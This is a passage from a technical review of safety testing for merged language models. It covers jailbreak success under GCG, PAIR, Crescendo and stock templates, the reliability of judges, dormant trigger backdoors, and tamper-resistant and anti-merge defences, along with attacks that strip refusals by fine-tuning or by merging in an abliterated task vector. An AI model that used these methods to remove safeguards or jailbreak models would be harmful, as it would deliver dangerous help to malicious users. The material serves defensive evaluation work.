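SkillSafe-Bench is the most thorough study of how merged models perform under different kinds of test. Ma, Shi and colleagues published it in August 2026 along with SubSafe-Merge. They merged two task vectors separately into each of three chat models, one from a harmless maths adapter and the other from an uncensored model. They used every combination of four merge rules (task arithmetic, linear averaging, TIES, and DARE followed by TIES) and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0, which gave 120 merged models.

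Every merged model was given the static test of 400 HarmBench requests, scored under the two-judge rule. Each was also given a school maths test, because a model broken by merging may refuse everything and so look safe. The table gives the range of static attack success rates (ASRs) across the four merge rules.

| Chat model, with its ASR before merging | Task vector | Coefficient 0.2 | Coefficient 0.6 | Coefficient 1.0 |
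|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (20%) | Maths | 15–18% | 8–10% | 11–12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (20%) | Uncensored | 24–27% | 46–48% | 60–61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (17%) | Maths | 7–8% | 7–8% | 7–8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (17%) | Uncensored | 18–21% | 30–31% | 53–55% |
| Mistral-7B (48%) | Maths | 50–52% | 64–65% | 64–65% |
| Mistral-7B (48%) | Uncensored | 51–52% | 59–62% | 64–65% |

The apparent safety gain from maths training on Qwen and Llama is mostly an artefact of the scoring. The two judges flagged 21% of the answers to HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text, while HarmBench's official check, which looks for word-for-word copying, flagged none. On Mistral, the same kind of maths training raised the attack success rate from 48% to about 65%, so people merging models can't assume that a skill that was harmless on one chat model will be harmless on another.

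The choice of merge rule changed the ASR by at most 3.5 points, but this comparison is limited because each merge contains only one task vector, so TIES has no conflicts to resolve. With one task vector, linear averaging and task arithmetic are also the same calculation if averaging means interpolating between the chat model and the specialist, so the differences of up to 2.6 points between them are probably noise. At a coefficient of 1.0, task arithmetic returns the specialist unchanged. The 120 models are effectively six fine-tunes applied at different strengths, and none combines two specialists, which is most people's reason for merging models.

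### Similar static scores, different resistance to jailbreaks

Ma, Shi and colleagues then ran a jailbreak search on the three unmerged chat models and six task-arithmetic merges of each, 21 models in total. They used GCG, the gradient-based attack, for 100 steps on 50 requests chosen at random from the 400.

Qwen's maths merge at 0.6 complied with 10% of these requests when they were plainly worded and 28% under GCG. The matching Llama merge went from 6% to 12%. With 500 GCG steps, Qwen's rate rose to 40% and Llama's stayed at 12%.

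Public jailbreak templates, which wrap a request in stock wording, showed a much clearer difference between the two models. When each request was tried plain and in five templates, at least one of the six prompts worked for 66% to 76% of requests to the Qwen maths merges and 22% to 24% of requests to the Llama ones. Someone who ran only the static test would have rated both sets of merges as safe.

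A fixed list of templates exposed Qwen's weakness, although Ma, Shi and colleagues conclude that merged models need testing with attacks that adapt to the model. On the Qwen merge at 0.6, one template alone succeeded on 74% of requests, slightly more than the 70% for the best of six. The best-of-six method picked the answer with the fewest signs of refusal, which wasn't always the most harmful one. The static test missed the weakness because of how its requests were worded, and rewording 50 of them would have exposed it.

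A failed jailbreak search is weak evidence of safety. The team also tried PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, and Crescendo, which works up to the request over several turns. To save compute, they used small models as the attackers. PAIR succeeded on 16% of requests to Qwen and 8% to Llama. Crescendo succeeded on 20% of requests to the unmerged Qwen model, while the templates had succeeded on 76%. GCG never succeeded against the unmerged Gemma-2-9B, although the templates worked on 64% of requests.

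GCG also did worse than plain requests on some models. Mistral's maths merge at 0.6 complied with 64% of requests as written and 54% under GCG. A real attacker would keep whichever version worked, so a tester should count a request as a failure if any version of it gets a harmful answer.

### Inherited weakness and damage from the merge

A high ASR under jailbreaks doesn't show that merging caused the problem. Two differences are easy to confuse:

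$$\text{gap} = \text{ASR}^{\text{jailbreak}}_{\text{merged}} - \text{ASR}^{\text{static}}_{\text{merged}}, \qquad \text{merge effect} = \text{ASR}^{\text{jailbreak}}_{\text{merged}} - \text{ASR}^{\text{jailbreak}}_{\text{unmerged}}$$

The gap measures how much a static test understates the danger, and the merge effect measures how much merging changed the danger. For Qwen's maths merge at 0.6, the gap under the templates is 70 − 10 = 60 points, but the merge effect is 70 − 76 = −6 points, so nearly all of the weakness was in Qwen before the merge.

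Ma, Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more chat models. The table includes Qwen2.5-7B for reference, and all merges use a coefficient of 0.6.

| Chat model | Static, unmerged | Static, maths | Static, uncensored | Templates, unmerged | Templates, maths | Templates, uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 10% | 46% | 76% | 70% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 14% | 28% | 54% | 70% | 70% |
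| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 2% | 14% | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 42% | 16% | 14% | 72% |

Gemma had the lowest static attack success rate (ASR) of the six chat models but was still easy to jailbreak, both before and after merging. Phi-4-mini resisted the jailbreak templates before merging, but merging the uncensored model into it raised their success rate from 16% to 72%. This is the clearest case of a merge making a model fragile, and the static test would also have detected it.

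The larger Qwen model is harder to classify. Its template ASR rose by 16 points with the maths adapter, but that is only eight requests. Chance would produce a difference of that size between two separate samples of 50 about one time in ten. Its static ASR also rose, from 8% to 14% of 400 requests, which is much less likely to be chance. The maths merge probably weakened this model somewhat.

Someone merging models can tell these cases apart by running the same jailbreak tests on the unmerged chat model. If that model fails, a better merge rule won't help much and they need a different starting model. If only the merged model fails, they should check the models that went into it or the merge coefficients.

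*A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, also from August 2026, covers merges of two specialists, which SkillSafe-Bench leaves out. The near-zero static ASR of its Llama 2 merges was typical, since the average for each of its six chat models was at most 4%. But jailbreak text developed on some merges of a chat model often worked on other merges of the same model, and worked much less well on merges of other chat models.

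The source of this shared weakness is unclear. The researchers trace it to the common starting model, but they also say it comes mainly from merging. Unmerged fine-tunes were less affected, which fits the second explanation better. A third possibility is that the text works best on merged models because the researchers developed it on them. Whatever the cause, two merges of one chat model don't provide independent evidence of safety, and a public jailbreak for one merge belongs in the tests for the others.

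### Small samples and a change of plan

Each jailbreak figure in SkillSafe-Bench comes from 50 requests, so one request changes it by 2 percentage points. Under GCG, the 95% confidence intervals for the Qwen and Llama maths merges overlap (17% to 42% and 6% to 24%). The difference under the templates, roughly 70% against 23%, is much too large to be chance.

Comparing each request with and without the attack makes better use of a small sample. For the Qwen merge, Ma, Shi and colleagues count eight requests that changed from safe to harmful under GCG and none that changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁸, or 0.8%. (The published rates differ by nine requests, so one verdict seems to have changed between analyses.) They didn't correct for testing 21 models, and 0.8% is above the corrected threshold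 of 5%/21, or about 0.24%.

They had also decided in advance to claim a general gap between jailbreak and static ASRs only if it averaged more than 15 points, with a confidence interval that excluded 10. The results didn't meet these conditions. Over all 21 models, the gap under GCG averages about 5 points. The 20-point gap they quote for Qwen covers only the unmerged model and the three maths merges, and including the three uncensored merges lowers it to 12.

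So they changed the main claim to say that static safety doesn't predict resistance to jailbreaks, and they disclosed the change. The new claim fits the results better, but they chose it after seeing the data, so it needs testing on other models. It also applies only to low static attack success rates, which don't show that a model is safe, whereas Mistral's high rate was a good warning.

### Whether the judges agree with people

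Researchers often measure a judge's agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. For the two-judge rule in SkillSafe-Bench, the observed agreement was 84% and chance alone would give about 53%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or 0.66. Used alone, HarmBench's classifier scored 0.78 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.42. On this sample, the second judge made the verdicts less accurate, though Qwen still did much worse than Llama when HarmBench's classifier was the only judge.

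*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four judges with human labels on 596 answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers the judge flags. The human labels imply a true attack success rate (ASR) of about 45%. The last column shows the ASR each judge would have reported, calculated from its precision and recall.

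| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted to judge | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to judge | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted to judge | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Either small Qwen model, used as a judge, would have made a dangerous set of answers look nearly harmless. Gao didn't tune the judging prompts, so better wording might help. But *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also found that ordinary chat models are erratic judges. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect judge, ranged from 0.07 to 0.58.

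Gao recommends multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision. That works only if harmful answers are about as common as they were when someone measured the precision. Gao's figures imply that HarmBench's classifier flags about 16% of harmless answers. If a merged model's true ASR were 5%, the classifier would report 0.974 × 5% + 0.16 × 95%, or about 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would lower that only to 17%. A better correction uses the false-alarm rate *f* directly:

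$$\text{true ASR} \approx \frac{\text{reported ASR} - f}{\text{recall} - f}$$

With these numbers it gives (0.20 − 0.16)/(0.974 − 0.16), or 5%. But *f* also depends on the answers. Plain refusals are easy to judge, and the two-judge rule flagged only 2% of Gemma's answers in total, so its false-alarm rate on them can't have been much above 2%.

Llama Guard 3's score as a judge can vary widely with the sample. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.90 for it on 97 answers, more than twice the SkillSafe-Bench figure. All five of its errors there were false alarms, and *MultiBreak* (2026) also found that it marks many harmless answers as unsafe. A published kappa is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will perform on a new merge.

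Judges can also miss partial compliance. Roy and colleagues describe merged models that briefly refused but then gave general strategies or parts of a procedure. Toxicity classifiers often scored these answers as acceptable. A tester who reads some of the full answers is more likely to catch them.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that a merged model refuses all 400 harmful prompts in a test. If it complied with a share *p* of such prompts, and the prompts were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the upper end of what the result allows:

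$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/400} \approx 0.0075$$

If a merged model refuses all 400 harmful prompts in a random sample, the tester can be 95% confident that it complies with no more than about 0.75% of prompts of that kind. If the sample has only 50 prompts and the model refuses them all, the limit is 5.8%. At a rate of 0.75%, the model would still give 7,500 harmful answers to a million such prompts.

The limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts. Attackers don't choose prompts at random, and Gemma's rate rose from 2% on plain requests to 64% with templates. Plain requests also don't test for an unknown trigger, so the Qwen merges that contained the dormant SMOKE model could pass no matter how many the test included.

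A clean test result is even weaker evidence of safety when the merge was chosen from many candidates. Song and Zheng note that automated searches for a good merge may evaluate hundreds of candidates, often on small subsets of the data to save compute. Suppose that 300 candidates each have a true attack success rate of 5%, and someone tests each on 50 prompts. Each candidate has a 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, chance of showing no failures, so about 23 will look perfect. Whoever picks one of those should test it again on prompts that were not used to choose it.

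### What a merger can realistically test

Even a small collection of adapters allows too many merges to test in advance. Ten adapters form 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 combinations of two or more. If each adapter can also have any of five coefficients, there are 6¹⁰ − 50 − 1, or about 60 million, possible merges even with a single merge rule. A GCG test like the one in SkillSafe-Bench takes about three hours per model on one large GPU, so testing just the 1,013 combinations would take more than four months.

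For the one merge that someone intends to use, most of the testing is cheap:

1. Put several hundred plain harmful requests to the merged model and to the unmerged chat model. In SkillSafe-Bench, this took minutes per model.
2. Put at least 50 of those requests to both models again in several public jailbreak templates. With six versions of each, that is only 300 more answers per model.
3. Test each skill that the merge was supposed to keep, along with harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch excessive refusal.
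4. Label about a hundred answers by hand, including some that the judge passed, to find out how often the judge is wrong on this model.
5. Run a jailbreak search if a suitable GPU is free. GCG takes about three and a half minutes per request at 100 steps, so all 400 requests would take nearly a day.

The first two steps would have exposed every fragile merge in the SkillSafe-Bench tables. If there is time to add only one of them to an ordinary static test, the templates are a better choice than the search, because they found far more on both Qwen models and Gemma and need no gradients.

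The tests should use the exact file, system prompt and chat format that people will use. Changing a coefficient, the merge rule or even the numerical precision makes a different model that needs its own test. A change in precision was enough to expose Chen and colleagues' dormant Llama model.

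## Safeguards built in before a model is released

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control what people do with them. If someone merges the model for malicious purposes and keeps the result private, only protections already built into the weights can help. Some developers train a model so that its safeguards survive tampering. Others alter it so that it works normally alone but stops working when someone merges it.

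### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance), an early attempt to make safeguards last. They assume an attacker who has the weights and enough compute for about 500 steps of fine-tuning, but far less than pretraining requires.

Ordinary safety training adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves safely as released. TAR adjusts them so that the model still behaves safely after an attacker has fine-tuned it. It minimises

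$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. 𝓛_TR is low when the tampered model is still safe, and 𝓛_retain is low when the untampered model keeps its ordinary skills. The two λs set the balance between these aims.

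Training starts from a model that already has a safeguard, such as refusals, and repeats these steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become, and calculate which change to its weights would make it safer.
3. Apply that change to the original model instead of the copy.
4. In the same update, train the original on ordinary text, and keep its internal activations there close to what they were before.

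Step 3 is an approximation, because an exact calculation would trace how a change to the original model alters all 64 steps of the attack. TAR treats the attack's total shift as fixed, so moving the original moves the tampered copy by the same amount. In the toy refusal score, suppose the original scores 1.0 and the attack subtracts 0.7. The copy scores 0.3 and complies. If training raises the original to 1.4 and the attack still subtracts 0.7, the copy scores 0.7 and refuses. An attacker who trains for longer may subtract more, so TAR can make an attack harder but can't rule it out.

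The choice of 𝓛_TR mattered a great deal. To protect against the relearning of hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the tampered copy for being uncertain about the next token, which obstructed the simulated attacker throughout the attack. Models trained instead to maximise the attacker's training error learned to make the error jump in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For refusals, they used a loss that rewards the copy for preferring a refusal to a compliant answer.

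TAR worked much better for hazardous knowledge than for refusals. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR answered an average of 35.2% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. With the other methods tested, the score recovered to between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%.

To test refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues ran five fine-tuning attacks and measured the attack success rate on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The rate averaged 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A model that complies with 64% of the prompts after tampering is not usefully safe, so the result was at best a sign that progress was possible.

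### Stronger fine-tuning attacks

Later tests gave less favourable results. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared 21 open-weight models under nine attacks. For each combination of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general knowledge score by no more than 10%, since an attacker has little use for a model that complies but has lost its general knowledge.

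Their main measure is the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers are. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of requests succeeded.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with built-in defences, including TAR. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, the largest improvement among the five, but it also cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, from about 45% to 18%. About 8 points of that loss came from answers that didn't follow the required format, and the rest from wrong answers. Lost knowledge may also explain part of the drop in harmfulness, because a model that knows less gives less specific and convincing answers to harmful questions.

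Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences on three models. TAR reduced the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two other defences left the Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of only 7% to 9%, and even then the models scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness. Greater size didn't help either. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on harmful examples with LoRA, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

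The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. With settings tuned for this attack, a defence called Booster cut the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, Booster and a version of TAR left every model at 0.82 or higher, whatever the settings. Such safeguards may therefore help someone whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but they don't stop someone who is trying to remove the refusals.

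### Why resistance to fine-tuning may not carry over to merging

Neither TAR nor TamperBench tested a merge. All of TAR's attacks fine-tune the model. Eight of TamperBench's nine attacks also use fine-tuning, two with harmless data and six with harmful data. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representations while the model runs.

A safeguard that fails against fine-tuning also fails against merging. An attacker can fine-tune a copy of the protected model on harmful examples and merge it back into the original. With a merging coefficient of 1, the merged model is identical to the harmful fine-tuned copy.

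Safeguards that withstand fine-tuning may not withstand merging. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each following the gradient from where the last one ended, so a safeguard could work by making those gradients useless to the attacker. Merging doesn't follow gradients. An attacker can compute a task vector from an unprotected model with the same base and add it to the protected model all at once. A model could therefore withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and still lose its refusals in a merge. Merging a TAR model with an abliterated version of the same chat model, at several coefficients, would show whether this happens.

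### Training against the merge itself

In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) simulate merges during training to protect a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text that lets the developer recognise that text. In the main version of their watermark, a secret key marks a quarter of the vocabulary as "green" at each point in the text, and the model slightly favours green tokens. A passage with many more green tokens than expected by chance probably came from that model.

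To put the watermark in the weights, a developer trains the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself. Merging then dilutes it like any other change. In merge-adversarial training, every step begins by mixing the current weights θ with the original unwatermarked weights θ₀:

$$\theta_M = \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0, \qquad \alpha \text{ drawn at random from } 0.1 \text{ to } 1$$

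The loss measures how far the next-token probabilities of this merged model are from those of the watermarked version, and the training step changes θ to reduce it. A linear merge makes the gradient easy to compute, since

$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_M}\mathcal{L}$$

TAR has to run a 64-step attack and approximate its effect, whereas the simulated attack here is one line of arithmetic and the gradient is exact.

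Suppose the watermark becomes detectable once the weights have moved 0.6 in some direction. If ordinary training moves them 1.0, a halfway merge leaves 0.5 and the watermark can no longer be detected. Training that includes halfway merges has to move the weights at least 1.2 for the watermark to survive. The weights of a real network can move in many directions, so training may lead to a more robust way of producing the pattern instead of just a stronger one.

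Scharff and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the watermarked model for German, maths and French, then merged the resulting models with one another and with the watermarked original. They set the detector to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts and measured the share of the model's texts that it recognised. With SLERP merges, the new training raised that share by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. Before any merge, the detector recognised 98.0% of English texts with the new training and 98.7% with ordinary watermark training, so the gain doesn't come from a watermark that was easier to detect in the first place.

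The training simulated only linear merges with the original model, but the watermark also lasted better under SLERP and TIES. The researchers didn't test DARE. In 93% of the settings compared, merging with the unwatermarked original left the watermark weaker than a chain of merges with fine-tuned models that kept the same share of watermarked weights. Training took six hours on eight GPUs instead of four hours on four, which tripled the GPU time.

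A developer could try the same loop on refusals by replacing the watermark loss with one that rewards the merged model for refusing harmful requests. That would address the loss of safety that Hu and colleagues measured when they merged chat models back toward their bases. Scharff and colleagues don't try this, and their results give little indication of how well it would work.

Refusals would be harder to protect than watermarks in one respect, because an unwatermarked model only dilutes a watermark, whereas an abliterated model's task vector directly counteracts refusals. If that vector subtracts 1.0 from the model's score at full strength, an aligned model must start at 1.6 to stay at the threshold of 0.6, and the attacker can then raise the coefficient to 1.5. Training could cover a range of coefficients, but an attacker can choose one outside it. A model with a starting score of 1.6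 might also refuse many harmless requests.

### Weights that only work together

Preventing merges altogether looks easier than making refusals survive them. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, so by 6 overall. Replacing the two weights with 20 and 0.3 still multiplies the input by 6, so nobody who only used the model could tell the difference. But averaging the weights of the two versions gives 11 and 1.65, which multiply the input by 18.15, about three times what either version does.

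Independently trained networks have this mismatch naturally, and some protections create it on purpose. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, do it with Merge-Lock, which alters a transformer's attention layers. An attention layer computes queries and keys from its input *X* with the matrices W_Q and W_K, and uses only the products of queries with keys. The developer picks a random invertible matrix *A* and multiplies one side by it and the other by its inverse transpose:

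$$(XW_QA)\,(XW_KA^{-\top})^\top = XW_Q\,A A^{-1}\,W_K^\top X^\top = (XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top$$

*A* cancels out, like the factor of 10 in the example. A second random matrix cancels out in the same way across the value and output matrices. The change needs no training and leaves the model's answers the same. The random matrices also serve as a secret key. A developer can give them to someone with permission to merge, who can then restore the original weights.

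PaRaMS, an earlier method from 2025, makes more restricted changes. In the attention layers, it multiplies matching rows or columns by plain numbers, as in the example, without mixing them. In the feed-forward layers, it reorders the internal units. If a layer's first and second units swap places, and the next layer's weights swap to match, the output stays the same. But averaging the layer with an ordinary copy then mixes unrelated units.

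Wang, Yang and colleagues report that merging in a model protected by Merge-Lock usually reduced the merged model's performance by over 95%, and that a technique for realigning the weights recovered only about 5%. They found PaRaMS much easier to reverse, with up to 95% recovered in many cases.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured similar damage in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*. They used task arithmetic to merge eight image classifiers, one of them protected. Average accuracy on the protected model's task was 67.2% with no protection, 5.5% with PaRaMS and 5.1% with Merge-Lock. When they merged Qwen2-7B models specialised in following instructions, maths and coding, the average score fell from 49.1 to about 3 with PaRaMS and 2 with Merge-Lock.

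### MergeGuard

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, take a different route with MergeGuard, which slightly changes what the model computes. It first fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights, to spread the skill over many small ones. The developer then switches off each layer in turn to find those that matter most, and leaves them alone. In the remaining layers, MergeGuard picks the more important weights and subtracts a small multiple β of the task vector:

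$$\theta_{\text{released}} = \theta' - \beta\,M\odot\tau'$$

Here θ′ and τ′ are the weights and task vector after the first stage, and the mask *M* is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 elsewhere. With β = 0.1, each chosen weight would lose a tenth of the change fine-tuning made to it.

In merges of ViT-L/14 image classifiers, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 12.2% on traffic signs and from 96.0% to 11.4% on handwritten digits. In merges with a Gemma 2 model, the school maths score fell from 69.6% to 1.5% and the coding score from 64.0% to 21.3%. Chen, Tsai and colleagues report a loss of less than 1.5% in the protected model itself.

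Their explanation is less convincing. They argue that the subtraction rotates the task vector, and that interference grows with the angle between the vectors in a merge. But multiplying some entries of a vector by 0.9 can turn it by at most about 3 degrees. Unprotected task vectors for different skills can also already be almost at right angles, as were the two that Choudhary and colleagues merged. If MergeGuard works, it is probably for some other reason.

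Guo and colleagues also found that MergeGuard works unevenly. In their merges of ViT-L/14 classifiers, average accuracy on the protected task was 43.4% with MergeGuard and 84.6% without it. The protection was strong for traffic signs and digits, the two headline tasks, but nearly absent for textures (64.7% with MergeGuard, 65.7% without).

MergeGuard tested two attacks designed around its own defence, which few other groups in this area had done. One subtracts a scaled copy of the protected model from the merged weights. The other estimates the hidden disturbance and retrains the model without changing the weights along it. MergeGuard reports that both attacks failed, but it assumes an attacker with too little compute for much retraining and excludes LoRA adapters, which many people merge.

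### Undoing the protection, and a proposed fix

In June 2026, Guo and colleagues reported that attackers could largely undo parameter-level protections such as Merge-Lock and PaRaMS with the help of the public base model. They propose a fix, Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning (ARF), which protects the model during training as well as afterwards. While the model learns its task, a penalty pushes each attention matrix *W* away from its value in the base model:

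$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{W}\max\big(0,\ \rho\,\lVert W_{\text{base}}\rVert - \lVert W - W_{\text{base}}\rVert\big)$$

With ρ set to 0.05, a matrix whose base version has length 100 is penalised until it has moved 5 units. The paper's printed formula has a minimum where this one has a maximum. A minimum would leave matrices close to the base unpenalised, which is the opposite of what the paper describes, so it is presumably a misprint. After training, the developer applies secret invertible matrices, as in Merge-Lock.

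The table gives average accuracy over eight image tasks for ViT-B/32, a smaller classifier. The last two columns cover merges with one protected model and show accuracy on that model's task.

| Protection | Model alone | Merged | Merged after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 67.2% | – |
| MergeGuard | 86.3% | 34.0% | 50.6% |
| ARF | 88.1% | 4.6% | 27.4% |

ARF is clearly better than MergeGuard in this comparison and reduces the model's accuracy less. It is only a partial fix, though, because the attack still raised accuracy from 4.6% to 27.4%, and to about 38% on two of the eight tasks. These results also come from the attack ARF was designed to stop, so they don't show how well it would work against an attack designed to beat it.

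### Adapters that work only at full strength

Methods that rely on paired matrices need access to all of a model's weights. Someone who publishes a LoRA adapter controls only the update ΔW, but the user's computer runs the sum W₀ + ΔW. If the publisher transforms ΔW without also transforming the base weights W₀, the transformation doesn't cancel out.

In *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted Merge-Lock to image-classification adapters in two ways. Even without any merge, average accuracy dropped from 88.1% to 6.3% with one version and 4.2% with the other. On the same model, adapters protected with PaRaMS still worked alone, but they merged about as well as unprotected ones.

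Their own method, TRAP², builds the protection in during fine-tuning, and works for adapters and full models. It starts from the fact that most merges rescale each update. Averaging eight adapters, for example, applies each at an eighth of its strength. TRAP² trains an update to work at full strength and fail at other strengths, by minimising

$$J(\Delta W) = \mathcal{L}(W_0 + \Delta W) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[w(s)\,\mathcal{L}(W_0 + s\,\Delta W)\big]$$

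where 𝓛 is the error on the task and *s* is a random strength that is not close to 1. The weighting *w*(*s*) = 1/*s* gives more importance to low strengths, where the training signal is weaker. The minus sign means that training rewards a high error at the wrong strength.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the random strength is 0.5, so *w* is 2. An ordinary adapter with an error of 0.1 at both full and half strength has *J* = 0.1 − 0.1 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.08. An adapter with the same error at full strength but an error of 2.0 at half strength has *J* = 0.1 − 0.1 × 2 × 2.0 = −0.3. Training therefore pushes towards the second adapter, although both work equally well when used as intended.

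On their own, the protected adapters were as accurate as ordinary ones, averaging 88.1% over eight image tasks. Jang and colleagues then merged eight adapters at a time, one of them protected. For the ordinary merge rules, they tried many coefficients and kept the best, to imitate someone determined to merge the adapters. They also tried merge methods that use examples from the tasks. Without an adapter, the base model scored 42.5%.

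| Merging method | Uses task examples | No adapter protected | One adapter protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | No | 48.3% | 23.1% |
| TIES | No | 48.0% | 36.5% |
| CART | No | 49.6% | 41.3% |
| RegMean | Yes | 49.1% | 9.5% |
| Chain of Merges | Yes | 64.8% | 32.3% |
| ProDistill | Yes | 73.8% | 49.2% |
| Fine-tuning after the merge | Yes | 56.9% | 45.5% |

The rows without task examples are a weak test of the protection, because even an unprotected merge beat the base model by only 6 or 7 points, so people would have little reason to make one. The ProDistill result is more informative. ProDistill learns the coefficients by training the merged model to imitate the separate models, and the protection reduced its gain over the base model from 31 points to 7.

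For fully fine-tuned classifiers, TRAP² cut the accuracy of a task-arithmetic merge from 50.0% to 28.5% and barely affected the separate models. There is less evidence for language models. Llama-3.1-8B adapters for two sets of school maths problems worked normally alone but failed when merged in pairs, over a wide range of coefficients. Each training step takes 1.72 times as long as usual, and the developer has to tune λ for every dataset.

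### Protecting ownership rather than refusals

The developers of these methods mostly wanted to protect ownership. Chen, Tsai and colleagues describe a "free-rider" who takes a specialist model's skill without permission. Wang, Yang and colleagues also emphasise developers' intellectual property, though they mention leaks of personal data and harmful merges. So their main tests measure how much skill a merged model keeps, not whether it refuses harmful requests. A merged model that has lost nearly all its skill probably can't give much dangerous help, but an attack success rate would be better evidence of that than a maths score.

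An attacker can also easily get around defences that break merging. The protected model works normally on its own, so anyone can still fine-tune away its refusals. With Merge-Lock and PaRaMS, models fine-tuned from the protected release inherit its altered weights, so they should still merge normally with it and with one another. The protection only breaks merges between these models and those built on the unaltered base.

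None of these protections helps against a malicious contributor, who wants the upload to merge well and so won't protect it. The same techniques could even serve as an attack, because a contributor could publish a useful adapter that ruins every merge it enters. Jang and colleagues found that a protected adapter often damaged its unprotected partner's skill too. They acknowledge this risk and recommend that publishers label protected models clearly. A saboteur would leave the label off, but an ordinary test of the merged model's skills would reveal the damage.

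Protecting a model's weights also blocks honest merges along with malicious ones. On a chat model, it would prevent merging halfway back to the base model, which improved Gemma's calibration, and any safety repair that blends in layers from an unprotected model. A developer using Merge-Lock can make exceptions by sharing the key. TRAP² has no key, so a developer using it would have to give trusted users a separate, unprotected version.

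## How the defences fare against attackers who know them

Attackers can read how a published defence works, so the accepted standard in machine-learning security is to test each defence with an attack designed against it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows that this standard is hard to meet, using defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. By 2020 nearly all such defences came with a defence-aware test, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen they chose, with simpler attacks than the defences' own developers had tried.

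A common mistake in testing defences was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. Language-model defences have fared no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

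A malicious contributor adapts to a defence by designing the upload around it. Write ASR(*D*, *u*) for the attack success rate when someone merges upload *u* using defence *D*, and *u*₀ for an upload designed without *D* in mind. Then

$$\text{ASR}(D, u_0)\ \le\ \max_{u}\ \text{ASR}(D, u)$$

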